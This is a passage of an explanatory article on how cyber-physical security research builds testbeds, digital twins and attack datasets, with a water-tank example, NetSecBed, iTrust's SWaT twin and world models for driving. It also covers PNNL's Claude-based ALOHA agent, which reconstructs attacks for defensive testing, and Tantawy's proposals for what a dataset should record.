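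Trainees and investigators use the town to practise following an attack and tracing its source. These exercises could produce unusually good recordings because the instructors know what the attacker did and when. But training does not require repeating an exercise identically or publishing its logs, and the FBI has not presented the town as a facility for outside research.

### Testbeds on an ordinary computer

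Anyone can download a software testbed. GRFICS and MiniCPS, two established examples, replace industrial components with simulations. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh rate VICSORT, a lighter, open-source descendant of GRFICS, as medium fidelity.

Many newer testbeds use containers. A container packages a program with the software it depends on, so that it runs in the same way on another computer. In *NetSecBed* (Bitzki, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026), each of 60 attacks has its own container, as do nine kinds of target, such as a web server or a database. The researcher chooses an attack, its intensity and the number of repetitions. The software then does the rest:

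1. It starts the target and lets it settle.
2. It launches the attack while normal users, also simulated, continue to send requests.
3. It stops the attack and watches the target recover.
4. It saves the traffic, the logs and the exact settings, and converts the traffic into a table for training detectors.

NetSecBed measures how quickly the target responds throughout an experiment and labels each measurement with the phase. SWaT's makers ran each attack once, whereas a NetSecBed user can repeat an attack fifty times overnight while varying a single setting.

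Containers reproduce traffic well because the programs in them exchange real packets, but they reproduce timing much less accurately. A PLC repeats its cycle every few milliseconds on hardware that does little else, while a dozen containers on a laptop share the same processor and can delay one another. A detector trained on the intervals between messages would therefore learn partly from how busy the laptop was.

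A container also doesn't simulate the physical process, so somebody has to write the model of the tank, and its errors will be the same in every run. Tantawy (2022) points out in *On the Elements of Datasets for Cyber Physical Systems Security* that ready-made virtual copies exist for office computers and routers but rarely for sensors and PLCs. PLCBench showed that a generic software PLC is only a partial substitute.

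NetSecBed has no attacks on industrial protocols, a limitation that Bitzki and colleagues list in their comparison. It could imitate an intruder breaking into the village water company's office server, but not the forged command to the pump. The researchers ran it on a laptop and a desktop without special equipment, which is good evidence that other people can install it. This does not show whether a detector trained on its traffic would work on a real network.

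Labshock, an industrial practice laboratory, needs only two gigabytes of memory, but LMU (2026) warns that it is proprietary and that its free version is restricted. Researchers who build on it could end up in the same position as those who built on LG's driving simulator.

### Fitting and checking a digital twin

A digital twin is supposed to behave like one particular plant. For the village tank, it could start from a single equation:

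change in level per second = (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

The engineer measures the area, then chooses the pump flow that makes the calculated levels best match a week of recorded ones. The engineer then checks the twin against a different week, not used in the fitting.

A digital twin's error depends heavily on how the engineer runs it. Suppose a pump raises the water in a tank by 2.0 millimetres a second, but the twin uses 1.9. If the twin receives the true level every second and predicts only the next one, its error is a tenth of a millimetre, which sensor noise would hide. If it starts at two metres and runs on its own, its level is ten centimetres too low by the time the real tank reaches four. If left running, the real pump takes 500 seconds to raise the water from four metres to the rim, and the twin's takes 526. A report that gives only the one-second error would make this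 twin look almost perfect.

Even a good match over several ordinary weeks doesn't show that the twin is accurate during the attack, because the recorded level never rises above four metres. If the tank has an overflow pipe at 4.7 metres and the engineer left it out of the twin, the twin will match every normal week and still predict a flood that could not happen. The most convincing check is to stage the same attack on the plant and the twin and compare the results.

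iTrust is well placed to do this. Its software twin of SWaT has been in use since 2020, including in NATO's Locked Shields exercise, and researchers can rent it. The twin can run alone, replay old data or take live readings from the plant, and iTrust has a program that launches attacks on both the twin and the physical testbeds. Yet iTrust's *Cyber Twins* gives no figure for how closely the two agree. The twin also communicates differently. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh list EtherNet/IP as SWaT's protocol, which iTrust was still adding to the twin. A detector that reads network packets might therefore fail to transfer from one to the other even if the simulated water behaved perfectly.

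Published checks of digital twins' accuracy seem to be uncommon, though nobody appears to have counted them. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh compare 20 twins by purpose, industry and capabilities but not by accuracy, although the papers on the individual twins may include tests that the survey table omits. They class only two of the twins as connected to real industrial equipment: one monitors a motor, and the other teaches engineering students about cocoa production.

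Sometimes there is no real plant to check the simulation against. In *Digital Twins of Cyber Physical Systems in Smart Manufacturing for Threat Simulation*, Lo, Win and colleagues built what they call a digital twin of a generic conveyor belt for less than £100, using commercial factory-simulation software and a cheap computer as the PLC. They simulated ten scenarios, such as the belt running too fast or backwards, ten times each. They trained six neural networks on 70 of the 100 runs and tested them on the other 30.

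The best networks classified 28 of 30 test runs correctly (93%), and the worst classified 26. With so few runs, the confidence interval for the top score extends from 79% to 98%, so the ranking is unreliable. The task was also easier than it sounds, because Lo and colleagues defined most of the scenarios by ranges of belt speed and gave the networks belt speed as an input. The networks mainly had to learn the limits of those ranges. Most networks misclassified the oscillating belt, a scenario with no fixed range.

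The work shows that a small group can build a safe, repeatable simulation for very little money, but it provides no evidence about how the networks would perform in a factory.

### Generated attacks and generated roads

If a plant is too dangerous to attack, a researcher can add attacks to its data instead. A crude way is to edit a recording. Suppose someone takes a quiet hour from the village tank and replaces ten minutes of level readings with 1.5 metres. The real PLC would have started the pump in response, but in the edited file the pump stays off. The test is too easy because any detector that has learned when the pump runs will flag the contradiction.

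A model of the plant avoids this mistake. The researcher feeds the false reading to a simulated controller, which starts the simulated pump, and every later reading changes accordingly. Tantawy recommends simulation for attacks that would be dangerous to stage, and prefers it to the common practice of duplicating the few attacks in a dataset. The attack still needs a realistic design. Most existing datasets use simple attack shapes, such as a sudden jump or a steady ramp, regardless of the process. Tantawy argues that the best shape depends on the plant, the attacker's goal and the detector the attacker is trying to avoid.

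A neural network can also learn to generate attacks from recorded examples, which adds variety but no new evidence about how well a detector works. Suppose a network trained on SWaT's 36 attacks produces 3,600 new ones, and a detector catches 83% of them. Treating these attacks as independent trials would give a confidence interval of 82.1% to 84.5%, compared with 68% to 92% for the same detection rate on the original 36. But the new attacks are variations on the old ones, so the narrower interval applies only to attacks like those the network generates, not to attacks that SWaT's makers never thought of.

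Driving research has its own version of this technique, called a world model. This is a neural network that learns from driving video to predict what the cameras will see next, given how the car steers and brakes. It responds to the car's decisions, so it can support closed-loop tests. It can also generate scenes that would be dangerous to stage, and these may look more like real video than scenes from a game engine.

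Testing a car on generated scenes means using one learned model to test another. If the generator and the car's object detector were trained on the same videos, anything rare in those videos will be unfamiliar to both. For example, the generator may smooth the unusual pattern of an attacker's sticker until the stop sign just looks dirty, and the detector then recognises it. The car stops and passes the test, but only because the generator didn't reproduce the attack accurately.

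For illustration, suppose a detector would miss the sign in 20 of 100 real scenes, and the generator makes the sign too easy to see when it draws 20 of those 100. If their errors are unrelated, the generator makes the sign too easy to see in about four of the 20 scenes the detector would miss, and the test records about 16 misses. If both models tend to fail on the same scenes, that overlap might be 15, and the test would record only five misses. The generator is equally accurate in both cases, and drawing more scenes of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

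Researchers can partly address this by keeping some real recordings out of the training data for both models, then comparing the detector's mistakes on these recordings with its mistakes on generated versions of the same scenes. To test attacks, the recordings must include real stickers or laser interference, so researchers again need a car, or at least a camera and a road. A simulator based on optics and geometry also helps, because its errors are less likely to coincide with the detector's.

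Generated data is more useful for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. If the car runs a generated stop sign with a sticker on it, engineers can print the same sticker and test it outdoors, but they have no comparable way to confirm a million successful stops.

### AI that reconstructs attacks

Even with a good simulation, a specialist has to work out how to run each attack in it. PNNL has tried to speed this up with ALOHA, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. PNNL (2026) describes a cycle in which defenders receive a report of an attack, ALOHA reconstructs it, and the defenders test their protections against it and improve them where necessary.

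Anthropic reports that PNNL researchers used Claude to reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant "in far less time" than a human expert would. That is plausible, given how well agents did against the controllers in PLCBench. But both organisations have an interest in the result, and Anthropic calls the work a proof of concept. It would be fairer to give ALOHA and several experts the same incident reports, then compare how many hours they took and what share of the attack's steps they reproduced.

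The method could help make up for the lack of sensor readings in official accounts of real intrusions by quickly turning each new advisory into a labelled recording. In 2022 Tantawy considered full automation of this work "still a distant goal", but it now looks considerably closer.

Faster reconstruction doesn't make the result more faithful. If an advisory leaves out how the intruder hid a rising water level, the agent has to invent that step, and nobody can compare its version with the real attack. A hundred attacks from one agent may also resemble each other more than a hundred from different intruders would. The agent also still needs a simulated plant to attack, so all the weaknesses of the simulation remain.

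AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that PNNL hopes eventually to make ALOHA open source. Releasing it would help university groups but also give intruders a tool for reproducing known attacks.

### What a dataset should record

Better records would make all of these facilities more useful. Tantawy has proposed what a dataset should contain, and the table applies the main requirements to the village tank.

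| Element | Why a researcher would need it |
|---|---|
| Outside disturbances, such as demand for water | A hot day can lower the level much as an attack might |
| Likely equipment failures | A worn pump also fills the tank too slowly |
| Irregular but legitimate traffic | Engineers sometimes change a set point by hand |
| Logs from the PLC and the operator's computer | They help to show who gave a command |
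| The whole route of an attack | The intruder may have been in the office network for weeks |
| Attacks that hide their effects | The screen may show three metres while the tank overflows |
| Test attacks that are absent from training | A detector should also catch attacks it has not seen |

Each row of data would have an identifier for the attack it belongs to and a label for the plant's state, such as normal operation or a failed valve. Models of the process and controller would be optional.

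The logs are the most distinctive requirement, because Tantawy found none in any existing dataset. Suppose the PLC is switched to manual and the pump is sped up. The command could have come from an operator, an intruder who had taken over the operator's computer, or another machine impersonating that computer. The command and the process data look the same in all three cases. The computer's log would contain the operator's actions in the first case, traces of the break-in in the second, and neither in the third.

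Tantawy also suggests comparing the recorded data with the two optional models. If the data don't match the controller's program, an attack is likely. If they match the program but not the physics, equipment has probably failed. This rule would mislabel the simplest attack on the tank as a sensor failure. When an intruder fixes the reading at 1.5 metres, the PLC runs the pump as programmed, but the reading doesn't rise as it physically should. Tantawy accepts that process data alone often can't distinguish attacks from failures, which is another reason to keep the logs.

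Two of the recommendations could make a dataset worse for some purposes. Tantawy recommends that datasets contain the falsified readings the operator would have seen instead of the true ones. A detector should receive only the falsified readings, but without the true level nobody can tell when the tank overflowed or whether the alarm came in time. A separate file with the true readings, used only for scoring, would solve this.

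Tantawy also advises removing repetitive data to speed up training, which might shrink a week of normal operation to a few hours. But the uneventful hours are needed to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. At 95% confidence, a week without a false alarm limits the rate to about three a week, while six hours without one only limits it to about twelve a day. Dataset makers could publish the short version for training and keep the full one for testing.

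The proposal is based on reasoning and a survey of datasets, not an experiment. Someone with a testbed could test it by running the same attacks and training one detector with the logs and another without them. Comparing which attacks each detector catches would show whether the extra recording is worth the effort.
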